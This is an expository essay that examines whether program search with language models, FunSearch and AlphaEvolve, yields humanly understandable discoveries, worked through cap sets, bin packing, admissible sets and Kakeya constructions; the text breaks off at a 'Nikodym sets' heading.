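# Does searching over readable programs make machine discoveries understandable?

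## How program search works, and what it claims about understanding

Program search is a method of automated discovery whose output is a program. A large language model (a neural network trained to continue text, including computer code) proposes programs, and a fixed piece of code called the evaluator runs and scores them. The model then bases its next proposals on the better ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) introduced the best-known version, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. A larger system, AlphaEvolve, followed in May 2025.

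The builders of these systems claim to have found new results. They also argue that, because the output is code, people can read it and understand what the machine found, which they cannot do with a long list of numbers or the weights of a neural network. Whether that is true depends on what the programs look like, what problem they solve and what we mean by understanding.

### Two example problems

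The cap set problem is a puzzle about points on a grid. Each coordinate takes the value 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around the edges, so that (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) count as a line. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the four marked X form a cap set:

```
2   .  .  .
1   X  X  .
0   X  X  .
    0  1  2
```

Three different points lie on a line only if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The marked points use only the values 0 and 1, so no three of them can have all different values in any coordinate, and no three form a line. Adding any of the other five points would complete a line with two of the marked points.

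The problem is to find the largest cap set in *n* dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around 3^1600 possibilities, far too many to try one by one.

Online bin packing is a problem from logistics and computing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Practitioners rely on heuristics, which are rules that work well without guaranteeing the best result. Two examples are first fit, which puts the item into the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it into the bin where it leaves the least room.

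Neither rule always uses fewer bins. Suppose each bin holds 10 units and the items arrive in the order 5, 7, 3, 5. First fit puts the 3 next to the first 5, which leaves no room for the second 5, so it needs three bins. Best fit puts the 3 next to the 7 and needs two. With the items 5, 6, 3, 4, 2, first fit needs two bins, but best fit needs three because it puts the 3 next to the 6 and leaves a gap of 1 that no item fits.

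The answer to the cap set problem is a set of points, and a program is just one way of writing it down, whereas in bin packing the program is itself the answer.

### The FunSearch loop

A FunSearch user starts by writing a Python specification with two parts, an evaluator and a skeleton. For cap sets, the evaluator checks that the proposed set contains no line and returns the number of points. The skeleton is a program that stays fixed except for one function. The cap set skeleton gives every point on the grid a number, sorts the points from highest to lowest, and adds each in turn unless it completes a line. FunSearch evolves only the priority function, which supplies the numbers and initially returns 0 for every point.

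A person could write the function by hand, giving priority 1 to points with no coordinate equal to 2 and priority 0 to all the others. In two dimensions, the skeleton then builds the four-point cap shown above. In *n* dimensions, it builds a cap set of 2^*n* points, by the same argument. That gives 8 points in three dimensions, where the best cap set has 9, and 256 in eight dimensions, where the record before FunSearch was 496. So one line of code can stand for a list of 256 vectors, and a reader can see from the line why the list is valid, although it is only about half as long as the earlier record.

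The bin-packing skeleton works the same way. It scores every bin with room for the item and picks the one with the highest score. The starting function is best fit, and the evaluator counts the bins used.

From this point the loop runs without human help. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations, called islands. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and, among programs with identical scores, shorter code. It prints the two in order of score as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with a comment describing the second as an improved version of the first. Below them it adds the header and matching comment for a third function, `priority_v2`, and the language model writes the body.

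The evaluator then runs the new program on a set of inputs, for example several values of *n*, and combines the results into one score. FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed the time or memory limit, or return something invalid. The rest join their parents' island. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Using separate islands preserves a variety of approaches, since a single population can fill up with near-copies of a mediocre program.

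The language model was Codey, a code model from Google's PaLM 2 family, with no extra training on these problems. The published results took on the order of a million samples from it. Luck also played a part, since only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set in eight dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of "diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas", from which the evaluator and the selection rule pick out what works. They do not credit it with much grasp of the mathematics. FunSearch gives each program a score but no argument for why it works, so readers who want to understand that have to find the reason themselves.

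The skeleton helps both the search and the reader. When the researchers removed it and asked for code that produced the whole ordered list of points, the results were much worse. Readers also know from the skeleton what the evolved function is for before they read it. A high number means "take this one first", and everything else in the program is human-written code with a known purpose. Some of the readability of FunSearch's output therefore comes from the people who set up the problem.

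### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the newer system with FunSearch point by point:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function | an entire code file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
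| Language model samples | millions | thousands suffice |
| Language models | small ones, no benefit from larger | benefits from the strongest |
| Content of prompts | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The loop keeps the same basic form. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton. The prompt contains earlier programs with their scores, and can also contain instructions, equations or whole papers. The language model usually responds with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. In the May 2025 version, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones. In the example that Novikov and colleagues print, the model also gives a few sentences of reasons before its edits. These are its reasons for trying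 a change, written before the evaluator has scored it, and they may have nothing to do with why the change works.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They argue that many of the objects mathematicians care about have short descriptions as code, while most mediocre ones probably do not. A search over programs can therefore test thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates, which helps make up for the fact that a language model takes far longer to write a function than a computer takes to change one point in a set. They also list similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, so the question of what people can learn from evolved code now applies well beyond one company.

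The row on length matters most for understanding. Several hundred lines spread over functions that evolved together are harder to understand than twenty lines that fill a known slot in a human-written program, even if every line is clear. AlphaEvolve also lets the user choose whether the program builds the object directly, as FunSearch's cap set programs do, or searches for it within a time limit. The code of a program that searches describes how it searches, so someone who reads all of it may still know little about the object it found.

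### What the authors claimed

The claim varies in strength. In the discussion section of the FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning that they are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". Earlier in the paper, they limit the claim to structured problems. They give two reasons to expect interpretable programs. FunSearch favours concise programs, and a language model trained on human code tends to write code that resembles human code, unlike older methods that evolved programs through random changes.

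In DeepMind's public announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) go further. They write that the system "isn't a black box that merely generates solutions to problems" and compare its output to the way scientists show their working. They quote Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a co-author of the paper, on the programs: "When I study them, I learn something."

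A FunSearch program is only partly comparable to showing one's working. It shows how to build the cap set, but not how the search arrived at the program after discarding a very large number of attempts, or why this priority function beats the others. A proof or a lab notebook would normally contain some of that.

Being easier to understand than a list of numbers is also a low bar, and the comparison suits one of the two problems much better than the other. One set of vectors from the FunSearch work has more than 200,000 members, while the program that generates it is only a few lines long and clearly easier to read. Bin packing has no such list. Romera-Paredes and colleagues instead compare evolved heuristics with neural networks, and argue that code is easier to deploy and check. But the obvious comparison is with best fit, a rule that takes one sentence to state, and the evolved rules look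 harder to understand than that. Even the short example in the paper has comments that the researchers added by hand.

### Three levels of understanding

Other researchers use the word "interpretable" for something more demanding. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They offered this definition only for their work on summarising large image collections with typical and untypical examples, not for programs. Interpretability in this sense can be measured. According to pages of the paper reproduced in Jitkrittum's (2017) slides of the same title, four participants sorted new animal pictures into groups, against the clock. They were right 87.5% of the time when they had seen typical and untypical examples, and 56% of the time when they had seen the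 raw images. With only four participants, this is little more than a pilot study, but the test has remained in use.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) likewise defines a good explanation as one that lets people anticipate a model's decisions on new inputs. It also warns that a simplified account may be easy to grasp but misleading, because it does not match what the system does. This applies to code as well. For example, "It packs the bins tightly" would mislead readers if the program sometimes does the opposite.

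The textbook chapter *Interpretability* defines interpretability in two ways, as how consistently a person can predict a model's result and as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision. People can predict a result without understanding its cause, as sailors did when they used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could say what caused them.

Understanding a program has three distinct levels. A program is *readable* if a competent programmer can say what each line does. It is *predictable from the code* if a reader can tell, without running it, how it will behave and where it will do well. It is *explained* if someone can say why it works, in terms that also apply to other cases.

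Best fit comes close to meeting all three. As a priority function it is a single subtraction with a minus sign in front. A reader can see that every item goes into the fullest bin that can take it, and there is a reason for doing so, namely that roomier bins stay free for larger items. Now change the last line:

```python
def priority(item, space):
    gap = space - item
    return -(6 * gap % 11)
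```

This toy function is easy to read. It subtracts the item's size from the free space in the bin, multiplies the result by 6, takes the remainder after division by 11 and flips the sign. With bins of 10 units, and an empty bin always among the options, it needs only two bins for each of the two short sequences of items above. Neither first fit nor best fit does this for both sequences, so an evaluator that used only those two would rank the toy function above them.

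Yet hardly anyone could tell from the code how the function packs. A reader has to work out its values for gaps from 0 to 9 to see that it prefers every even gap to every odd gap, and smaller gaps to larger ones within each group. A reader who knows this can predict each placement, including some strange ones. For example, if an item of size 2 arrives and the only bin in use has 5 units free, the item goes into a new bin.

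This still doesn't explain the rule's advantage. The rule may suit a stream of mostly even-sized items. Only an odd item can exactly fill an odd gap, so even items should stay away from bins with an odd amount of space. The code alone doesn't show whether this is the reason. If it is, the advantage should disappear when odd and even sizes are equally common, the 6 and the 11 are incidental, and the same idea could be written much more plainly. If it isn't, the good result on two sequences was probably luck.

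Part of the dispute over program search is about which of these levels its builders promised. Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez, two French computer scientists who work on scheduling, examine FunSearch's bin-packing rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025). They quote the sentence about interpretable programs and hold it to the standard of Kim and colleagues, by which interpretability means that people grasp the motivation behind an algorithm's behaviour and gain new knowledge from it. Their test is stricter than the one in the image study, where participants predicted single results, which anyone patient enough can do by hand with code. Herrmann and Pallez ask whether someone who looked at the evolved code could have predicted that it would beat best fit.

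The sentence they attack holds up by its own definition, because "easier to read than a list of numbers" implies little beyond the first level. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues also report that inspecting the code gave them a new insight into the cap set problem, and the FunSearch announcement presents this as a model for how people and the system can work together. These are claims about explanation, and it is fair to ask how often they hold.

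The available evidence addresses different levels of understanding. A mathematician's report of having learned something from a program can establish that the program contained an explanation, but not how often this happens. Outsiders who analyse an evolved heuristic can find out whether its behaviour was visible in the code or only in experiments. Theory about description length gives reasons to expect structure in short programs, and experiments that reward brevity can test how much it reduces performance. Only studies with users directly measure whether people predict better when they can see the code. Use in production shows that engineers trusted the code enough to run it, but they may not know why it works.

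## What mathematicians learned by reading FunSearch's cap set programs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report two cases in which they read an evolved program and learned some mathematics from it. One program built a record cap set in eight dimensions, and reading it helped them find a much simpler description of the set. The other solved a related problem and had a symmetry that nobody had specified. When they searched only for solutions with that symmetry, they got better results. They published the programs and described how they read them, so anyone can check how much of each finding was in the code.

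### The 512-point cap set

FunSearch's record cap set in eight dimensions has 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. The priority function behind it is about thirty lines long. It repeatedly compares entries near the start of a vector with entries near the end. Python counts positions from 0, and `v[-1]` means the last entry, so the comparisons `v[1] == v[-1]`, `v[2] == v[-2]` and `v[3] == v[-3]` pair up the eight positions like this:

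```
position   0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
partner    -   7   6   5   -   3   2   1
```

The function treats vectors without a zero separately. For these, it amounts to the following:

```python
score = 8 + 8 ** 2
for i in (1, 2, 3):
    if v[i] == v[-i]:
        score *= 1.5
score += 8
for i in (1, 2):
    if v[i] == v[-i]:
        score *= 1.5
```

Vectors with zeros go through a more complicated calculation. A match between entries 1 and 7, or between 2 and 6, first halves the score and later multiplies it by 1.5. If there are several zeros, the first multiplies the score by 4 and the last by 0.5. A programmer can follow each step, but the purpose of the steps is hard to see.

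In the supplement's longer account, Romera-Paredes and colleagues started with the program's output, though the main paper gives the impression that they got their simpler description by tidying up this code. They looked at the 512 vectors in the order the program had added them and noticed that the first 128 had no zeros. The next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. A cap set is unordered, so this pattern was easy to spot only because the skeleton adds vectors by priority.

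There are 256 vectors without a zero, since each of the eight entries can be 1 or 2, and the cap set contains half of them. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code. They saw that it compared mirrored entries, and they called the number of matches "reflections". The zero-free vectors in the cap set are exactly those with at least two reflections.

The count is easy to check by hand. Each of the three mirrored pairs either matches or doesn't, which gives eight equally common patterns. One pattern has three matches and three patterns have two, so half of the 256 vectors qualify. Working through the code above also shows why the skeleton picks these vectors first:

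| Matching pairs | Vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 32 | 564.75 |
| 1–7 and 2–6 | 32 | 382.5 |
| 3–5 and one other | 64 | 255 |
| only 1–7 or only 2–6 | 64 | 174 |
| only 3–5 | 32 | 116 |
| none | 32 | 80 |

No vector with a zero scores more than 216, so the 128 vectors in the top three rows come before all the others. They can't block one another, since no three vectors with only 1s and 2s form a line. A reader can therefore predict this quarter of the cap set from the code.

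The rest is not. After the first 128 vectors, what the skeleton adds depends on which vectors would complete a line with two earlier ones, and the priority function contains no information about that. The researchers worked out the remaining conditions by studying the vectors themselves, with the idea of reflections to help them. Their final description has four groups of 128:

| Nonzero entries | Condition |
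|---|---|
| 8 | at least two reflections |
| 4 | nonzero entries in one of 8 listed sets of positions |
| 4 | nonzero entries in one of 16 other listed sets, and exactly one reflection |
| 5 | zeros in one of 8 listed sets of positions, at most one reflection, and no nonzero match in the pairs 1–7 and 2–6 |

The evolved program contributed one good idea to this description. The lists of positions came from the data without an explanation, so a reader may well ask why they contain these positions and not others.

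### From a description to an explanation

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say which vectors belong to each group but not why the groups fit together without creating a line. Reflections explain part of this. Suppose a vector from the second row of the table, with its nonzero entries in positions 0 to 3, lies on a line with two zero-free vectors from the cap set. The zero-free vectors must then agree in positions 0 to 3, where all three values have to be equal, and differ in positions 4 to 7, where the other vector has a 0. Each of the three mirrored pairs has one position in each half, so exactly one of the zero-free vectors has a match in each pair. Together they have three matches, but each needs at least two to be in the cap set, so the line can't exist.

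The same argument works for all eight sets of positions in that row, because each takes one position from every mirrored pair. It also shows the purpose of the two-out-of-three threshold. A full proof would have to rule out the other kinds of line too, but this kind of reason explains a result rather than just describing it. The argument is much easier to find from the hand-written description than from the evolved function, where the threshold doesn't appear and the reader has to reconstruct it from the scores.

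The researchers also noticed that their construction resembles the famous Hill cap, an older construction with 112 points in six dimensions, the largest possible size there. They print code for the two side by side. The Hill cap consists of 32 vectors with no zeros and 80 vectors with three nonzero entries in certain positions. In their version, the 32 vectors with no zeros are those with one or three reflections. They suggest that the resemblance might lead to constructions in higher dimensions.

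The Hill cap and the 512-point cap set are less alike than they look in the code. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) describes the Hill cap's 112 points without mentioning reflections, and identifies the 32 zero-free vectors as those with an even number of 1s. This is equivalent to requiring an odd number of matches among the three mirrored pairs, because a matched pair contains two 1s or none and an unmatched pair contains one. The equivalence holds however the six positions are paired, so the reflection has no real role in the Hill cap. It does matter in the 512-point cap set, where changing the pairs changes which vectors have at least two matches.

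The two sets do share their general make-up. In each, one part contains half of the zero-free vectors and another contains vectors with half their entries nonzero. The Hill cap's list of positions also follows a rule, since any two positions occur together in exactly two of its ten sets of three. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give no comparable rule for the 24 sets of four in their construction, and there seems to be no published explanation of the 512-point cap set as a whole or of its resemblance to the Hill cap.

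### How admissible sets give bounds

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. If *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity is the supremum of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) over all *n*, which is roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each extra dimension. Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity, because joining copies of its vectors end to end in every combination produces a cap set in more dimensions. The Hill cap gives a bound of 112^(1/6), or about 2.1955. The 512-point cap set, though a record in eight dimensions, doesn't improve on this bound, because it gives only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181.

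The better bounds come from combining different cap sets. Tyrrell, who builds on work by Yves Edel, uses three cap sets in six dimensions, *A*₀, *A*₁ and *A*₂, with 12, 112 and 112 points. A vector of 0s, 1s and 2s specifies which of these sets to combine, and in what order. For example, (0, 2, 2) means joining a point from *A*₀, a point from *A*₂ and another point from *A*₂, which gives points in 18 dimensions. The points produced by a single vector always form a cap set, and combining the points from several vectors gives a larger cap set as long as the vectors form what is called an admissible set.

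In the version that matters here, a set of vectors of length *n* is admissible if

- every vector has the same number *w* of nonzero entries, and no two have them in the same positions;
- for any three of the vectors, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2.

The vectors (0, 2, 2), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) are a small example. Their middle entries are 2, 0 and 1, so the second condition holds. An admissible set that has one vector for every choice of *w* positions is as large as possible, and its name is I(*n*, *w*). One that may be incomplete is called A(*n*, *w*). Tyrrell's formula for the number of points that a full set produces is

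```
binomial(n, w) × |A0|^(n−w) × |A1|^w
```

Used once, this gives poor bounds, because *A*₀ is so much smaller than the other two sets. Tyrrell therefore starts with a round that uses a simple admissible set of *k* vectors. This replaces *A*₀ with a cap set of 12*k* × 112^(*k*−1) points in 6*k* dimensions, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ with cap sets of 112^*k* points. For *k* = 7, the replacement for *A*₀ is three-quarters as large as the others. If I(12, 7) then supplies the recipes, the result is a cap set in 504 dimensions with

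```
792 × (3/4)^5 × 112^84  ≈  188 × 112^84
```

points. Joining Hill caps end to end would give 112^84, so the recipes multiply the size by about 188. Taking the 504th root gives a bound of 2.2184.

Finding large admissible sets is the hard part. Tyrrell found an I(11, 7) with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a long list of logical conditions. The search took too long until he added extra conditions, for instance that the first two nonzero entries of every vector must differ. He arrived at these by studying smaller admissible sets and by "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". This gave a bound of 2.2180, slightly above the 2.2173 that Edel reached in 2004.

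### The symmetry in the I(12, 7) program

FunSearch found an I(12, 7), using a skeleton like the one for cap sets. With shorter variable names, the first priority function that produced it comes to this:

```python
score = 0
for i in range(12):
    here, back = v[i], v[i - 4]
    a = 0.9 ** (i % 4)
    b = 0.98 ** (30 - i % 4)
    if here == 1: score -= a
    if here == 2: score -= b
    if here == 1 and back == 1: score -= b
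    if here == 2 and back != 0: score -= b
```

The function compares each entry with the one four places earlier. For the first four entries, the index `i - 4` is negative, so Python counts from the end of the vector. The function therefore compares position 0 with position 8, position 4 with position 0, and position 8 with position 4. These three positions form a cycle, as do (1, 5, 9), (2, 6, 10) and (3, 7, 11). The numbers `a` and `b` depend only on the remainder when `i` is divided by 4, which is the same for all three positions in a cycle. The score is therefore the sum of four separate scores, one for each cycle.

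Rotating one triple, so that each of its entries moves to the next position in the circle, leaves the score unchanged because every entry still has the same entry behind it. For example, if positions 0, 4 and 8 contain 1, 1 and 2, they contribute −2*a* − 3*b*. After a rotation they contain 2, 1 and 1, and still contribute −2*a* − 3*b*. The order around the circle does matter, since the values 0, 1, 2 contribute −*a* − 2*b*, whereas 0, 2, 1 contribute −*a* − *b*.

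A reader can see this symmetry in eleven lines of code, but only by thinking about negative indices and remainders. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch again, starting from this function, with a score that they hoped would also reward interpretability. The new score was the size of the admissible set minus a millionth of the number of vectors that were left out despite having a higher priority than some vector in the set. They reasoned that a function is easier to interpret if it describes the set closely and leaves less for the skeleton to filter out.

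The resulting function has nine conditions, compared with four in the first. The researchers found the longer one more revealing because several of its conditions depend on all three positions of a triple at once. The main paper prints this version as the discovered program, and only the supplement explains that it came from a second run aimed at interpretability. So it isn't a typical example of what the search produces without that aim.

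The mathematicians could not tell from reading the program whether the admissible set itself had the symmetry. Two vectors that are rotations of each other have the same priority, but the skeleton still has to take one first, and that choice may rule out the other. A function that returns 0 for every vector is also symmetric, but it is not guaranteed to build a symmetric set. The researchers therefore checked by computer and found that rotating any of the four triples leaves the set as a whole unchanged.

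That was surprising, because they estimate that fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets have this symmetry. Yet three of five test runs found a full set, and each found a symmetric one. They think this is because symmetric sets take less information to specify.

### What the symmetry made possible

The researchers then rewrote the skeleton so that it builds only symmetric sets. Up to rotation, a triple can have just seven patterns, which are 000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 and 222. (A pattern such as 112 would put three vectors with the same nonzero positions into the set.) The skeleton chooses a combination of patterns and adds all the rotations automatically. With 24 positions, there are about 282 billion vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s, but only 7^8 combinations of patterns, or about 5.8 million. Searches that had been hopeless became possible:

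| Admissible set | Vectors | Bound on the capacity | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(10, 5) | 252 | 2.2173 | Edel |
| I(11, 7) | 330 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| I(12, 7) | 792 | 2.2184 | FunSearch |
| I(15, 10) | 3,003 | 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| A(21, 15) | 43,596 of a possible 54,264 | 2.2200 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| A(24, 17) | 237,984 of a possible 346,104 | 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |

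Most of the improvement over Tyrrell's bound came after the researchers had read the program. This makes the I(12, 7) case stronger evidence than the 512-point cap set. The new description of that cap set is more satisfying than the old list, but it didn't lead to a larger one. The symmetry was a hypothesis about other admissible sets, and the hypothesis held. Symmetric full sets exist for lengths 3, 6, 9 and 12 with every possible number of nonzero entries below the length, and the method also worked beyond those cases.

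The supplement also contains something close to a controlled comparison. Without the symmetry, FunSearch found I(12, 7) but not I(15, 10). With it, two of five runs found I(15, 10). The researchers also ran 1,024 copies of a SAT solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. With Tyrrell's extra conditions, the solver found I(11, 7) but neither of the larger sets. However, they did not report giving it the symmetry. A conventional solver might have done well with the same hint, in which case FunSearch's value here was in supplying the idea, and other methods could have done the rest.

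All of these numbers are far below the best upper bound on the capacity, 2.756, which Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017. Ellenberg later co-authored the FunSearch paper. Tyrrell calculates that the approach itself can give no more than 124^(1/6), or about 2.233, with these three six-dimensional cap sets, no matter which admissible sets are used.

### Later bounds and the reuse of the cap set

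Others have since raised the lower bound. In *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) credit a newer AI-assisted search, X-evolve, with better admissible sets than FunSearch's. They also prove that joining copies of one fixed cap set end to end can never give the best possible bound. In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) lists the X-evolve bound as 2.2203 and a later one announced by Eric Naslund as 2.22175, and claims a new bound of 2.2292. Lu's proof relies on a long computer calculation. If it is correct, the new bound improves on FunSearch's by about four times as much as FunSearch's improved on Tyrrell's.

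Lu's method is mostly new mathematics by a human author, but it also uses the 512-point cap set. Lu deletes the first entry of each vector, which leaves points in seven dimensions. Exactly 160 of these points come from two different vectors, and the construction builds on those 160 points. Lu works from a file that lists the 512 vectors and uses neither the evolved program nor the idea of reflections.

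A reader could have predicted the number 160 from the hand-written description. Position 0 has no mirror partner, and the conditions in the description depend only on whether its entry is zero, not on whether it is 1 or 2. Each of the 320 vectors with a nonzero first entry therefore has a twin that differs from it only in that entry, which makes 160 pairs. So the description lets a reader foresee facts about the cap set that nobody had in mind when writing it. But the one later construction known to have used the cap set needed only the list of vectors.

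### Who did the reading, and which programs taught something

The people who learned from these programs were unusually well placed to do so. They had chosen the problem and written the skeleton, and Ellenberg had helped to prove the best upper bound on the capacity. They could also rerun the search to get a clearer program, and test each guess by computer. Someone with less knowledge might have read the same lines and noticed that the code referred four places back, without seeing why that mattered. We can't tell from these cases how often that would happen.

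Romera-Paredes and colleagues print about a dozen evolved programs for mathematical problems, but they describe learning something about the mathematics from reading only two of them. Another program, a few lines long, matches the best known results for five versions of a problem about ring-shaped graphs. They recommend it to mathematicians for further analysis, which suggests that they had not worked out why it succeeds.

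Other programs look much harder to read. The function used to build the 43,596 vectors of A(21, 15) adds up long products of neighbouring entries. It also contains a variable called `coeff` that is set to 0 at the start and never changes, so one line of the formula always adds nothing. That line is still in the printed program, even though the researchers lightly edited the programs by removing unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments. They offer no interpretation of this function or of the one used to obtain the record bound of 2.2202. By that stage the symmetry is in the skeleton, and the evolved part is again a formula that works for unknown reasons.

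Nobody compared a group of mathematicians given the programs with another given only the vectors. Mathematicians can also learn from lists alone. Tyrrell had no program to read when he studied small admissible sets and guessed the patterns that made his own search succeed. The first pattern in the 512 vectors, the three blocks with eight, four and five nonzero entries, was also found before anyone had gone back to the code.

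## Programs that state a general construction

The symmetry in the I(12, 7) program carried over to larger admissible sets, but the FunSearch researchers learned this only by testing it after the search. Georgiev and colleagues build this kind of test into the search. In what they call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a single program that takes the problem size *n* as input and must return a good construction for every *n*. The evaluator runs the program on many sizes and averages the scores, so a program scores well if its rule works for every size and gains very little from storing the best known answer for one size, such as *n* = 11.

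A successful program of this kind amounts to a conjecture that the same construction works for sizes nobody has tried, and someone still has to prove it.

### Showing the system only small cases

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve generalized better when they gave it less information. When they wanted interpretable programs, they showed it earlier solutions only for small values of *n*, which they think encourages more fundamental ideas. They present this as a lesson from experience and give no figures for it.

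The first is an old puzzle in which *n* identical blocks must balance at the edge of a table with the top one sticking out as far as possible. After one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve had a program that works down from the top, placing the edge of each block directly under the centre of mass of the blocks above it. The next version used a formula instead, in which block *k*, counting from the top, sticks out 1/(2*k*) of a block length beyond whatever is below it. Four blocks therefore reach 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 25/24 of a block length, so the top one is completely clear of the table. Both programs build the same stack, but a reader can see why it balances from the first and easily work out how far it reaches from the second. The answer is well known, though, and the language model may have recognised the puzzle even though the prompt disguised it.

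The second example comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. For *n* = 2025, an easy construction needs 4,048 tiles and the best one needs 2,112. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings whenever *n* is a perfect square. Some of its programs built them directly, while others worked "without identifying the underlying mathematical principle", as Georgiev and colleagues put it. The evaluator had scored only perfect squares, and the program whose results they plot was optimal for only some of the other sizes. So a program can score perfectly on many sizes without containing a clear rule, and a rule may hold only for the kind of sizes that the evaluator tried.

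### A Kakeya set in three dimensions

The Kakeya problem uses the same sort of grid as the cap set problem, but each coordinate runs from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*, and all arithmetic wraps around at *p*. A line is the set of *p* points reached by starting at one point and repeatedly adding the same step. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. For *p* = 5, the three-dimensional grid has 125 points and 31 directions.

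Mathematicians already knew that the smallest Kakeya set in three dimensions has about *p*³/4 points when *p* is large. The best known construction had ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² points plus an error of order *p*. AlphaEvolve found several new constructions, including one with at most ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points, which works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Let *g* = (*p* − 1)/4, and call a number a square if it equals some number times itself modulo *p*. For *p* = 5, the squares are 0, 1 and 4. A point (*x*, *y*, *z*) belongs to the set if at least one of these conditions holds:

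```
1.  y + z + x² + g  and  y − z + x² + g  are both squares
2.  x = 0  and  y + z²  is a square
3.  x = 0  and  z = 0
```

A few lines of algebra show why this is a Kakeya set. Take the direction (1, *a*, *b*) and a line that starts at (0, *y*₀, *z*₀). After *t* steps, the first expression in condition 1 is

```
t² + (a + b)t + (y₀ + z₀ + g)
```

This equals (*t* + (*a* + *b*)/2)², a square at every step, as long as *y*₀ + *z*₀ + *g* = ((*a* + *b*)/2)². The second expression gives the same equation with *b* replaced by −*b* and *z*₀ by −*z*₀. The two equations can always be solved for *y*₀ and *z*₀, so every *a* and *b* has a suitable starting point. This covers 25 of the 31 directions when *p* = 5. Condition 2 covers five more by the same method, and condition 3 covers the last.

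The argument also explains the size of the set. About half of all numbers are squares modulo *p*, and condition 1 requires two values to be squares, so about a quarter of the points qualify. The constant *g* doesn't affect this estimate or the existence of the lines. It affects only how much the three pieces overlap in the plane *x* = 0. For *p* = 5, the set has 53 points with *g* = 1, but would have 55 with *g* = 0. A reader who follows the algebra can therefore distinguish the one real idea in the definition from the fine-tuning.

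Georgiev and colleagues handed most of this work to other AI systems, because checking so many promising constructions by hand would have been tedious. They gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which proved the construction correct and derived an exact formula for its size. They compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also had AlphaProof, another Google system, translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This was possible because the proof needed only elementary, though long, counting arguments that Lean's library already supported.

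The code was useful here because it described the set exactly for every suitable prime, which no list of points could do. But it was Deep Think that read the code, and the Lean proof would be just as valid if no person had understood the program or the argument. In this case, readable code helped one machine check another's work, but it helped people only if someone worked through the algebra.

### Four and five dimensions

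In four dimensions, many of the methods that had worked in three stopped working. AlphaEvolve still found a construction, again for primes with remainder 1, with

```
(1/8)p⁴ + (19/32)p³ + (11/16)p²
```

points, plus an error of order *p*^(3/2). Deep Think's proof revealed where this odd error term comes from. Counting the points involves elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. The number of solutions to such an equation modulo *p* is close to *p*, but it can differ from *p* by up to about 2√*p* in an irregular way. The construction itself consists of polynomial conditions about squares, much like those above, so a reader of the code could follow every condition without suspecting that elliptic curves had anything to do with the size of the set.

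Because the error was irregular, Georgiev and colleagues had no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof, so they had to check it by hand, as they did for a similar construction in five dimensions.

On closer inspection, the four-dimensional construction turned out to be largely known. Apart from changes of variable, it matches one that Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao published in 2021, except on a three-dimensional part of the grid, where the two are fairly similar. The improvement is in the lower-order terms, which Bukh and Chao had not tried to optimise. AlphaEvolve's prompt did not include their paper, though it may have been in the language model's training data. The construction was short enough for an expert to compare it with the older one.

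### Nikodym sets

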